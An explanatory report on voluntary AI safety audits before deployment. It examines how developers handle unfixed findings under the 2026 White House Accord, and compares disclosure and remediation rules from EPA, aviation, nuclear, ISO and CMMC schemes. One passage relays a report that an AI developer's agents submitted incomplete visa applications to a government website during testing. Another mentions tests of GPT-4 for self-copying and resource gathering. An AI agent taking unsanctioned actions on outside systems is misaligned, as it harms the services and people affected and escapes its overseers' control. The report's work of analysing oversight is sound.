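# Voluntary AI safety audits before deployment and the handling of findings left unfixed

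## What a voluntary pre-deployment audit is and what it can require

In an AI safety audit, a qualified outside party systematically checks an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. Since about 2023, companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, have let outsiders examine some of these models before release, mostly by choice and under private agreements. Outside audits are long established in banking, manufacturing and health care but new in AI, where no general rule yet covers cases in which an auditor finds a problem that the developer hasn't fixed by the planned release date.

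### Testing a model and auditing a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for work that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An evaluation is a narrower test or analysis that measures some property of a model, system or organisation, and one audit may use many evaluations. An auditor may also verify single facts, such as how much computing power went into training.

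To see the difference, suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes code. The developer claims that a filter stops at least 99% of requests for help breaking into other people's systems, and that an employee looks at every suspicious account within a day. An outside tester sends the model 1,000 such requests and gets four usable answers. This test is an evaluation, and its result supports the claim about the filter.

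An auditor of the company starts from the same claims and asks for the review team's records. The auditor finds that the queue of suspicious accounts is nine days long, that engineers switched the filter off for one group of large customers, and that a product manager acting alone can loosen it on the night before launch. The 1,000 requests could not have revealed any of this, because none of it is a property of the model. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one tested part an "abstraction error". On their account, risk comes from software, computing hardware and the company's decision-making together, so a good test result for the model covers only part of the risk.

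A finding is a documented gap between what the auditor observed and the criteria or claims under audit. The nine-day queue is a finding, but the four usable answers are not, because the developer never claimed to stop every request. They would be a finding if it had claimed to stop 999 requests in 1,000. An auditor will therefore find little when a developer claims little, unless the criteria come from somewhere else. Brundage and colleagues accept this dependence, writing that auditing needs a meaningful set of safety and security standards and strong incentives to meet them.

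Remediation is a change that removes the cause of a finding or reduces its risk to an agreed level. Suppose an audit finds a backlog of suspicious accounts awaiting review because the developer has too few reviewers. Hiring more reviewers would count as remediation, as would automatically suspending suspicious accounts until someone has looked at them. Borrowing staff for a weekend to clear the backlog would not count, because the developer would still have too few reviewers.

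### Internal use comes before release

Brundage and colleagues define deploying a system as making it available for "direct, economically relevant use by internal or external parties". By this definition, a company has already deployed a new model if its engineers use it to write the company's own software. The phrase "pre-deployment audit" is therefore slightly misleading, because most people mean an audit before public release, and by then the model may have been in use inside the company for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. At launch, the company said its staff had been using the model for support, sales and programming.

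A developer can also give selected outside organisations access to a model without releasing it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and then added another 150 organisations. A model released this way has no single release date, so an auditor who wants a finding fixed "before release" has to specify whether giving 150 outside organisations access counts as release.

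AI systems can also cause harm before public launch. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August 2026, while the company was testing the agents. A rule that only holds back public release would not have applied to this case, and in the invented example it would not cover an unfiltered copy of the coding model on the engineers' own machines.

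### Three meanings of "voluntary"

A "voluntary" audit can mean one in which the developer is free to decide whether to admit an auditor, to set the terms of the audit, or to decide whether to act on the findings. The terms are who the auditor is, which records the auditor sees, how long the work lasts and what anyone may publish.

A developer can have one of these freedoms without the others. Suppose no law requires the developer of the coding model to hire an auditor, but it hires one anyway and agrees in the contract not to release the model while a severe finding is open. The developer chose to have the audit, but once it signs, it is no longer free to ignore a severe finding, because releasing the model would breach the contract. Conversely, if a hospital chain buys only audited models, the developer has little choice about having an audit, but it may file the report and change nothing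 unless the purchase terms require more.

A voluntary audit can require anything the developer will agree to in a contract, which could include deadlines and a veto. But a developer that finds the terms too demanding can walk away, and then nobody outside the company sees its records. Customers, insurers and governments can make developers more willing to accept demanding terms by making an audit worth having. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to write audit requirements into their purchasing for this reason. They also point out that if only the careful companies take part, those companies take on the burden of audits while the public remains exposed to the rest, a problem that no contract between one auditor and one developer can solve.

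Developers currently make wide use of their freedom to set the terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, access usually comes through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Control over publication matters most for unfixed findings, because a developer that decides what is published also decides whether anyone outside learns that a finding is still open.

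### Outside testing from GPT-4 on

Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI reported in its system card, a developer's account of its tests and safeguards, that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the test) and did not have the version that was released to the public. This was an evaluation by the definitions above, and OpenAI set its terms.

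The UK and US governments then set up their own bodies for this work, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two bodies found safety issues that developers addressed before release.

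That is evidence that outside testing leads to fixes without legal compulsion. It is weaker evidence about what happens in general, because a developer has good reason to mention the problems it fixed and little reason to mention the ones it left. When the developer also has a say over publication, fixed problems will make up a larger share of the public record than of what the testers saw. The reported fixes therefore don't show how often developers released a model with a known finding unfixed.

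In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking for more time with unreleased models. Access is still voluntary, but the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had 90 days. The shorter period leaves less time to deal with findings, because testing, fixing and retesting must all fit within it. If a problem is found on day 25, five days remain to fix it and test the fix.

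### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The most prominent promise of outside audit so far is one page long. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is here simply the president's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. (Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged earlier that month to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period.)

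The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments, under which each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works. It will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and designate an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

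The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". To the signatories' credit, this is closer to an audit of the company than to a test of a model. But so far, the company itself decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests and it does, an auditor who kept to the wording would have nothing to report.

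The signatories want issues "promptly identified and resolved" but give no more specific timeframe. The internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated", and the board committee has the same duty for "any issues identified". The company's own staff and directors therefore decide when a problem is solved. The commitments give the auditor no role after it delivers its report, not even to retest fixes, and they do not make a release depend on whether findings are still open.

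Lawyers and reporters found other gaps in the document. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories accepted no penalties or supervising agency and did not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to work out standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats the Accord as a turn away from the June order and towards what the president called "self-policing".

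The Accord therefore slightly changes each of the three freedoms. The six companies have said publicly that they will have an outside auditor, so refusing one would now be somewhat embarrassing. They keep nearly all their freedom over the terms. They have promised to act on findings but have set no date, and nobody outside the companies is responsible for checking that they do.

### What has followed the Accord

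On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. Clayton said its first meeting produced "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented" (RedState, 2026, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*). The group also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including model control and accountability.

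Clayton has talked about compulsion, though chiefly for incidents rather than audit findings. He told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. An incident is a harm or near miss that has already happened. A finding can exist for months without one, so a company could meet a strict duty to report incidents while holding an audit report with many unfixed findings.

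Deadlines followed on 3 December, when members of the task force met the signatories. The White House's list of signatories now had SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, the companies were to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. These details come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards on how to audit internal controls.

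The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards for the controls, and neither CNA nor Folha de Pernambuco gives a date for the standards on auditing those controls. So the first auditors will probably have to agree on their criteria with the company that hires them. The minimum standards could fix the weakness in "operating as intended", since an auditor could then judge a filter against something other than its designer's goals. Much depends on how demanding the standards are, and the companies that must meet them play a large part in writing them. Neither outlet mentions a deadline for a company to fix what its auditor finds.

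### Who decides on the release

Five parties have a stake in an open finding, and their powers are very unequal. The table shows those powers when the contract with the auditor has no special terms.

| Party | Part in the audit | What it can do about an open finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Admits the auditor, agrees the terms, gives access, makes the fixes | Fix it, limit the model's use, delay the release, or release anyway |
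| Auditor | Examines the company and its models, records findings, reports them | Report it to the company |
| Government institute | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Tell the developer, and advise |
| Customer | Relies on whatever part of the report it receives | Decline to buy, or ask for conditions |
| Public | Carries part of the risk | Very little, unless somebody publishes the finding |

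The developer makes the release decision, and neither the Accord nor the June order gives it to anyone else, though state and EU law impose some duties. Under the Accord, the internal team and the board committee both have a duty to see that findings are fixed. Both are part of the company, and the four commitments give neither a vote on a release.

Leaving the release decision to the developer has some merit, because the developer knows the model best and responsibility is easier to assign when one party decides. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that break into websites. An auditor with a veto would share responsibility for every release it allowed, and few auditors may want that.

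A developer has a conflict of interest when it judges the safety of its own models. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that is trying to improve its models, move fast and keep its market position while also deciding when those models are too dangerous to release. They mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outside auditor is meant to correct for this, but the correction is only partial if the company weighs the auditor's findings under the same pressure.

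Suppose the coding model is due out on Thursday and the review queue is still nine days long. The engineers have written a tool that suspends suspicious accounts automatically, but nobody outside the company has tested it. The developer could postpone the launch, release the model only to customers it knows, release it to everyone and record which executive accepted the risk, or release it and tell no one about the queue. The six signatories have promised that the problem will be fixed, and all four options are compatible with that promise as long as the fix comes eventually. The promise therefore doesn't settle what should happen when a finding is still open on the planned release date.

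## Deciding whether the audit is for learning or for pressure to fix

Before a developer and an auditor agree on rules for open findings, they have to decide whether they want the audit to help the developer learn about weaknesses it doesn't yet understand or to pressure the developer to fix weaknesses it would otherwise leave alone. These purposes conflict because the people who know most about the weaknesses work for the company under pressure.

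### Candour and consequences

A learning audit depends on staff being candid. In the example of the coding model, an engineer who knows that the filter is off for one group of large customers can say so in the first interview. The auditor might need weeks to discover this alone, or might never think to look. The two of them can then work out why somebody switched the filter off (perhaps it blocked too many harmless requests) and how to repair it. The conversation has no bad consequences for the engineer or the company, so the engineer has little reason to hold back.

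An audit meant to change behaviour attaches consequences to its results. A severe finding might delay the launch, appear in a public report, or let a large customer out of its contract. The engineer then has to think before mentioning the filter, because doing so could delay colleagues' launch. Even if nobody lies, the auditor can learn much less, because the company may send a lawyer to every interview, staff may stop putting their doubts in writing, and managers may negotiate a scope that leaves out the large customers.

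A company can also avoid bad results by not looking for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe this worry in environmental law. Firms can examine themselves more cheaply and effectively than a regulator can, but they fear that the regulator will use what they find against them. Not looking may well be worse than concealing a problem, because somebody at the company knows about a concealed problem and may quietly fix it.

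Removing the consequences also reduces the pressure to fix what the audit finds. Suppose the engineer speaks freely, the auditor explains the problem well, and the fix would delay the launch by two weeks. The developer now understands the problem but has the same commercial reason to launch on schedule. A learning audit can inform a developer about a risk, but it does little if the developer understands the risk and still prefers to keep the launch date. It could even do some harm, because the developer can truthfully tell its customers that an outside auditor has examined the system while leaving the problem unfixed.

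The choice therefore depends a lot on why findings stay open. Candour is worth more than pressure if developers mostly leave problems unfixed because they haven't noticed or understood them, but pressure is worth more if the main reason is that fixing is expensive. The public record is too biased towards fixed problems to show which reason is more common among AI developers.

### A small model of disclosure

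A toy model shows that an auditor can have some of both. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of any real developer.

Suppose a developer knows about a problem that the auditor doesn't. If the developer discloses the problem, it suffers a loss p, such as a delay or a penalty, and gets help worth b. If it conceals the problem, someone finds it anyway with probability q, and the developer loses p plus an extra k for concealing it and gets no help. With probability 1 − q, nobody finds the problem and the developer loses nothing.

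Disclosure then has a net cost of p − b, and concealment has an expected cost of q(p + k). The developer does at least as well by disclosing when

p − b ≤ q(p + k), which rearranges to p(1 − q) ≤ b + qk.

The left side, p(1 − q), is the developer's expected saving from concealing, the cost p multiplied by the chance of escaping it. The right side is the help it loses plus the expected extra penalty. Dividing both sides by 1 − q gives the largest p at which disclosure is still worthwhile.

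| Help (b) | Extra cost of concealment (k) | Chance that someone finds the problem (q) | Largest tolerable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.3 | about 7.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | about 2.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3 | about 11.4 |

If concealment carries no extra cost, the developer stays silent when disclosure costs more than about 2.9. An extra cost of k = 10 raises that limit to about 7.1. With that extra cost in place, doubling the chance of detection nearly triples the limit, because the developer is more likely to incur k and less likely to escape p. More help from the auditor also makes disclosure more attractive, which is a reason to hire one who understands the systems well enough to help.

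A developer that discloses never incurs k. Penalties can therefore fall on concealment and on failure to fix, while discovering a problem carries little penalty. An auditor who wants candour only has to remove the consequences that follow from disclosure and can keep the rest.

Penalties for failure to fix need care because they can add to the cost of disclosure. Suppose disclosure itself costs nothing, but a developer that misses the deadline for fixing a disclosed problem pays 20. A developer that thinks it has a one in four chance of missing the deadline faces an expected cost of 5, which is below the limit of 7.1 in the table's first row, so it discloses. If it thinks the chance is one in two, the expected cost is 10 and it does better to conceal the problem. The developer therefore conceals the problems that are hardest to fix, which may be the ones the auditor most needs to know about.

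A smaller penalty would reduce this effect, but it would also reduce the pressure to fix findings. It may be better to let an honest developer avoid the penalty. The developer could get more time if it accepts an interim restriction, which is a temporary limit on users, functions or access that lowers the risk while the finding remains open.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) analyzes self-reporting more rigorously than the toy model does. It adds self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement, in which the enforcer catches only some offenders, and finds two advantages. The enforcer doesn't have to spend resources identifying people who report themselves, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. The toy model ignores the second advantage. A developer that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat higher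 p than the table shows, because concealment is a gamble.

The toy model also leaves out several things that matter for an audit:

- It treats the developer as one person. In practice an engineer may fear for a bonus and stay silent even when the company would gain from disclosure.
- It assumes that the developer already knows about the problem, so it can't represent a company that avoids looking.
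- It assumes that the auditor can tell concealment from ignorance. If the auditor sometimes gets this wrong, an honest developer also has to worry about k.
- It doesn't count harm to the public, or show whether a disclosed problem gets fixed.
- It takes the auditor's honesty for granted, although that may depend on who pays the auditor.
- It starts after the developer has agreed to the audit.

The last omission matters especially for voluntary audits. In theory, an auditor could get any amount of candour by raising q and k. But raising q requires deeper access and raising k requires a penalty clause, and a developer with a lot to hide can refuse both.

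### Aviation and nuclear power

American aviation lowers p for individuals. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe situations to NASA, which can't punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, generally doesn't use the reports for enforcement, and it can waive the penalty for an unintentional violation reported in time. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere.

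An AI audit could borrow the practice of having one body receive reports and another impose penalties. It could also protect the person who reports a problem without excusing the company from fixing it. The auditor could promise never to pass on the name of the engineer who mentions the filter, while the company remains fully responsible for switching it back on. This would remove much of the engineer's reason to stay silent without giving the company a reason to leave the filter off.

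It's harder to say how much the aviation scheme has improved safety. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 report by the US General Accounting Office, according to which the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the scheme's overall effectiveness. The scheme is a good example of how to design protection for reporters, but it is weak evidence about results. NASA also can't order an airline to fix anything, so a developer that copied only the reporting system would learn about more problems but still need some other reason to deal with them.

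The American nuclear power industry keeps its plant reviews from the public but still uses them to put pressure on companies. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to review how a plant operates, and it keeps the results confidential. But executives at other utilities learn how the plant compares with theirs, and insurers take the results into account, so a bad review can embarrass a chief executive and cost the company money.

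So a confidential audit can still have consequences. In the model's terms, p is lower than it would be with publication, but well above zero. Peer reviewers may also increase q, since someone who runs a similar plant knows where problems are easy to miss. But because the results are confidential, outsiders have trouble checking how well the pressure works. They also can't easily separate INPO's effect from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that inspects the same plants and can order them shut.

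AI developers would probably find peer review harder to accept because they compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show unreleased models to a rival's engineers. Pressure from insurers is also uncertain because insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject these requests. If insurers can exclude those risks, a poor audit result gives them little reason to charge more.

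### Reduced penalties at the Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used something close to the toy model since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them can avoid most of the penalty. The revised terms, in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divide a civil penalty into a part that recovers the money the company gained by breaking the rule and a "gravity-based" part that serves as punishment.

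A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the punitive part of the penalty. If it meets every condition except having found the violation systematically, through an audit or a compliance management system, it pays a quarter of that part. EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of the company, though individuals remain liable for their own crimes. EPA can still recover the company's financial gain from the violation, so that it doesn't get ahead of law-abiding competitors by delaying compliance.

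Suppose a company saved $30,000 by breaking a rule and the punitive part of the penalty would be $100,000. If an inspector finds the violation, the company owes $130,000. If the company reports it and meets all nine conditions, it owes at most $30,000. Ignoring the cost of the fix, reporting costs less on average than staying silent when the chance of getting caught is above about 23%. If the company found the violation by luck, it would owe up to $55,000 after reporting it, and the threshold would rise to about 42%. The discount therefore works best when companies expect inspections.

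The discount's conditions keep pressure on the company to report violations promptly and fix them. The company has to disclose the violation in writing within 21 days and correct it within 60, or notify EPA before then that it needs longer. It also has to take steps to prevent a recurrence. The discount isn't available for a violation that closely resembles one at the same site in the past three years, or for breaking the terms of an earlier order or agreement. The company also has to discover the violation before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower's report.

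EPA also has a useful answer to the problem of telling concealment from ignorance. The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation may have occurred. EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so a company can't delay the start of the 21 days by saying that its manager never drew the obvious conclusion. An AI audit contract could define knowledge of a problem the same way.

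EPA doesn't promise secrecy. It won't use an audit report to start an investigation, but if it has independent evidence of a violation, it may ask for any relevant information. It firmly opposes state laws that give companies immunity or make audit reports privileged, meaning that authorities can't obtain them as evidence. In its view, privilege hides the causes of violations from law enforcers and people who have been harmed. However, Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Allowing companies limited privilege for self-reporting emissions reduces pollution* (2013) summarises a study of manufacturing firms in which limited privilege reduced pollution and saved regulatory costs. EPA may therefore be right to oppose broad privilege but too strict in opposing narrow forms of it.

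Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures under the Audit Policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication that quotes EPA's figures. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and EPA denied relief on those grounds fewer than a dozen times. This could mean that EPA applies the exclusion leniently or that companies rarely disclose violations that serious.

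Some evidence supports the less flattering reading. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that self-reported violations were typically relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compares 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that didn't but had broken at least one environmental law. It also finds that companies use the policy more for violations of reporting requirements than for serious emissions or permit violations. The comparison with ordinary enforcement isn't entirely fair to the companies, since inspectors may concentrate on serious violations while internal audits turn up minor paperwork violations too.

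The structure of the penalty may explain part of the pattern. A company saves almost nothing by failing to file a form, and EPA can waive the financial part of the penalty when the gain is insignificant, so disclosure is nearly free. A company that failed to install pollution control equipment may have saved a great deal, and it could owe all of that back even after the discount. The same could easily happen in an AI audit. A developer might disclose fifty gaps in its documentation without mentioning the one missing safeguard that would delay the launch, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of candour.

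Evidence about the role of inspections is mixed. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* finds no sign that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy, which fits poorly with a model that depends so heavily on q. But every company in its comparison group had already come to the authorities' attention for a violation, so the group may have faced more enforcement than companies in general. Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose after greater regulatory scrutiny. The model's prediction about q is plausible, but these studies don't confirm it.

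### Whether companies that report themselves improve

A company may disclose a violation because it takes compliance seriously, or because it wants to look as if it does. Toffel and Short tested which explanation is closer to the truth at industrial sites subject to the US Clean Air Act. They matched sites that had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy with non-disclosing sites in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The full matched sample had 19,986 sites, 688 of which had disclosed violations.

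Toffel and Short counted accidental and other abnormal releases, such as those from a ruptured tank, at the sites that had to report toxic emissions. After disclosure, the expected number of releases fell by 20% relative to the matched sites, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. The improvement came mainly from sites with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23%. At sites with recent violations or enforcement actions, the estimated fall was 7%, which they couldn't distinguish from no change.

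Regulators seem to have noticed the same difference. After disclosure, they inspected sites with clean records 23% less often but didn't measurably reduce inspections at other sites. EPA hadn't promised this reward, and some of its staff weren't inclined to give it. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". That suspicion is part of p, even though no penalty schedule includes it.

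In the journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) again report that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is decent evidence that disclosure can go together with real improvement, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other, because companies chose whether to disclose. A new plant manager who cares about safety could explain both the disclosure and the drop in accidents, and matching on past inspections wouldn't reveal that. The sites also reported their own releases.

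The difference between sites with good and bad records matters most for audit design, though it's only suggestive (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold). If the difference is real, a programme built on candour helps companies that already have the will and skill to comply, and does much less for the rest. An AI auditor would have difficulty telling these groups apart at first, because few developers have a public record of how they handled earlier findings, so the first audit would have to start that record.

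### Choosing between three designs

In a confidential learning audit, only the developer's staff and board see the findings, and the developer faces no penalty for leaving them unfixed. Many companies already have something similar in-house. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board and are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. Outside specialists can do part or all of the work. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extends to company-wide governance and controls, so most of these developers could probably learn something from a confidential audit.

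One objection to a learning audit is that the developer can read the report and launch the model anyway. Defenders can reply that a board which has received a severe finding in writing can no longer plead ignorance, and that some developers would refuse any stricter audit. Both points seem right. They make a learning audit a sensible choice for a first engagement or for untested methods, where the auditor may be wrong about what counts as a problem, but they don't make it a good basis for telling customers that a model is safe to buy.

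An audit with consequences is the other extreme. The developer and the auditor agree on the criteria in advance, and an open severe finding delays the release or triggers some other penalty, however the auditor learned of it. Critics will say that developers won't volunteer problems under these terms, so the auditor will learn only what it can find unaided. The model suggests that if the auditor has deep enough access and the penalty for concealment is heavy enough, the developer is better off disclosing a problem even when disclosure has serious consequences.

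That reply is weaker today than it may be in a few years. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, ranked by how much confidence each supports, and place the best current practice at the lowest grade. Auditors at the lower grades rely more on information from the company, so q is probably low for anything that staff don't volunteer, and an auditor that attached consequences to every finding would be punishing its main source of information.

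A two-stage audit tries to encourage staff to keep disclosing problems. In the first stage, they can do so without penalty to themselves or the developer, and the auditor helps fix the problems. The auditor also keeps a list of the problems without naming who raised them. In the second, formal stage, the auditor checks the list and looks for anything missing from it. The developer now faces consequences for problems it disclosed but didn't fix, and heavier ones for problems it knew about but left off the list.

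In the coding example, an engineer mentions the disabled filter and the nine-day queue during the early phase. By the formal phase, the filter is back on but the queue is just as long. The developer receives no penalty for the filter, but the queue counts as a failure to fix. The auditor also finds emails in which two managers discuss the product manager's power to loosen the filter without anyone else's approval, a problem nobody had put on the list. The developer receives the extra penalty for concealing that problem, even if it can fix it in an afternoon.

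Staff may realize, however, that this protection is limited. The auditor will follow up in the formal phase on whatever they disclose in the early one, so a developer that expects to miss a deadline still has a reason to keep quiet. The same problem arises with hard fixes in the model. The two-stage design can't remove it, but can reduce it by offering more time in exchange for an interim restriction, and by ensuring that concealing a problem always has worse consequences for the developer than disclosing it.

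The most dangerous problems need a separate rule. EPA withholds its discount from violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, which is understandable but gives companies the least reason to disclose the worst cases. An AI audit could instead still protect the disclosure but require an immediate restriction on the model. If an engineer reported that the filter had failed completely, neither the engineer nor the company would be penalized for the report, but customers would lose access to the affected function that day.

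For a developer willing to accept some consequences, the two-stage audit looks like the best default. Confidence in it should be moderate, because the case for it rests on an analogy with EPA's policy and on a toy model. It also takes longer than a single audit, and major models appear roughly every 110 days, according to a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. But the early phase can start before the model is finished. Gomez and colleagues expect the results of governance audits to stay valid much longer than those of model tests, because decision rights and escalation procedures change infrequently. An auditor could therefore examine the review team, the customer exemptions and the product manager's powers during training, and leave tests of the model for the formal phase.

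## How established certification schemes treat findings that stay open

The formal phase of a two-stage audit needs rules for findings the developer hasn't fixed by the end. Other industries already have such rules. The four schemes described here cover management systems, defence contractors' computer networks, airlines and garment factories. They differ mainly in which findings a company may leave open temporarily and who can learn about them.

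### Management systems and ISO/IEC 17021-1

A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work, such as information security. Companies hire certification bodies to certify their management systems, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs how those bodies work. Bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in 2023, also follow a supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks these bodies, and its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) is based on the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1.

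Auditors under this standard call an unmet requirement a nonconformity. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor ones can count as a major one if they concern the same requirement and together indicate a systemic failure. If an auditor checks 200 suspicious accounts at the coding model's developer and finds one that waited two days for review instead of the promised one day, the nonconformity is probably minor. The nine-day queue is major because the review process no longer achieves its purpose.

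The certification body then requires the company to make both a correction, which deals with the immediate problem, and a corrective action, which removes the cause. Borrowing the weekend staff would be a correction, and adding the extra reviewers would be a corrective action. Schellman, a certification body, keeps a nonconformity open if the client sends an acceptable plan and evidence of the correction but no evidence of remediation.

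Before issuing a first certificate, a certification body must verify the fix for every major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to review and accept the client's plan. For example, TÜV NORD CERT checks before its decision that the corrections and corrective actions "are accepted", which is less strict than checking that they work. A newly certified company can therefore still have unfixed minor nonconformities. The auditor usually looks at them on the next surveillance visit, and the first such visit takes place no more than 12 months after the certification decision, according to training slides by IAS (2021), an accreditation body.

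The standard lets the certification body decide how long a company has for each fix, but it limits the time for major nonconformities. At a first certification, the body has six months from the end of the main audit, called stage 2, to verify the fixes. If it can't, it has to repeat stage 2. A company that is renewing its certificate has until the old one expires. Under the clause reproduced in European Accreditation's *EN ISO/IEC 17021-1*, the body may not extend the certificate if it can't verify the fix for a major nonconformity by then. The company has six months from the expiry date to finish the outstanding work and get the certificate back. After that, it needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

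These limits also stop a company from stretching out an audit. When asked about a stage 2 audit with a nine-month gap in the middle, European Accreditation replied that the gap itself suggested serious problems. It doubted that the interrupted audit could take less time than a new one, and asked whether the first part's results were still valid.

If a serious problem comes up while a certificate is in force, the certification body can suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company hasn't solved the problem by the body's deadline, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows it to the parts of the company that comply.

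The certification body has more power than the outside auditor in the White House Accord, who only reports. Under the NABCB checklist, the body must have a legally enforceable agreement with each client and keep authority over its certification decisions. But the client pays the body and can move to another one. The standard partly guards against this. According to the IAS slides, a body that takes over a certificate must obtain sufficient evidence about earlier corrective actions, so a company can't escape a nonconformity simply by changing auditors.

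Outsiders learn little about open findings. A customer can ask whether a certificate is valid, but the audit report is confidential, and a company with ten open minor nonconformities has the same certificate as a company with none. The annual ISO Survey counts certificates, not findings, so it does not show how long nonconformities typically stay open.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also provides no direct evidence about a particular model. It covers, for example, how the developer decides to switch off a filter, but not how many dangerous requests the filter stops. The law does not make release depend on the certificate, so a developer that lost it could still launch a model the next day.

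### Conditional status for defence contractors

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to show whether contractors protect sensitive government information. Its rules for open findings are the most exact of the four schemes. Most of the detail concerns Level 2, which has 110 security requirements that an assessor marks as met or not met. According to Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy that sells help with certification, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance.

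A contractor that falls short can still get a conditional status if it writes a plan for the remaining gaps. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the regulation, gives the conditions:

- The score divided by the number of requirements is at least 0.8, which means at least 88 points out of 110.
- No requirement in the plan is worth more than one point. The only exception is encryption that the contractor uses but that lacks a particular federal validation, which costs three points.
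- The plan contains none of six named requirements, although some of them are worth only one point. They include the written security plan itself, control over connections to outside systems, and logs of who enters the building.

A contractor that fails only 22 one-point requirements, none of them on the list of six, scores exactly 88 points and gets conditional status. A contractor that fails only one five-point requirement, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), scores 105 points but gets no status. The 0.8 threshold limits the number of small gaps, while under the other two conditions a single large gap rules out conditional status, whatever the total score.

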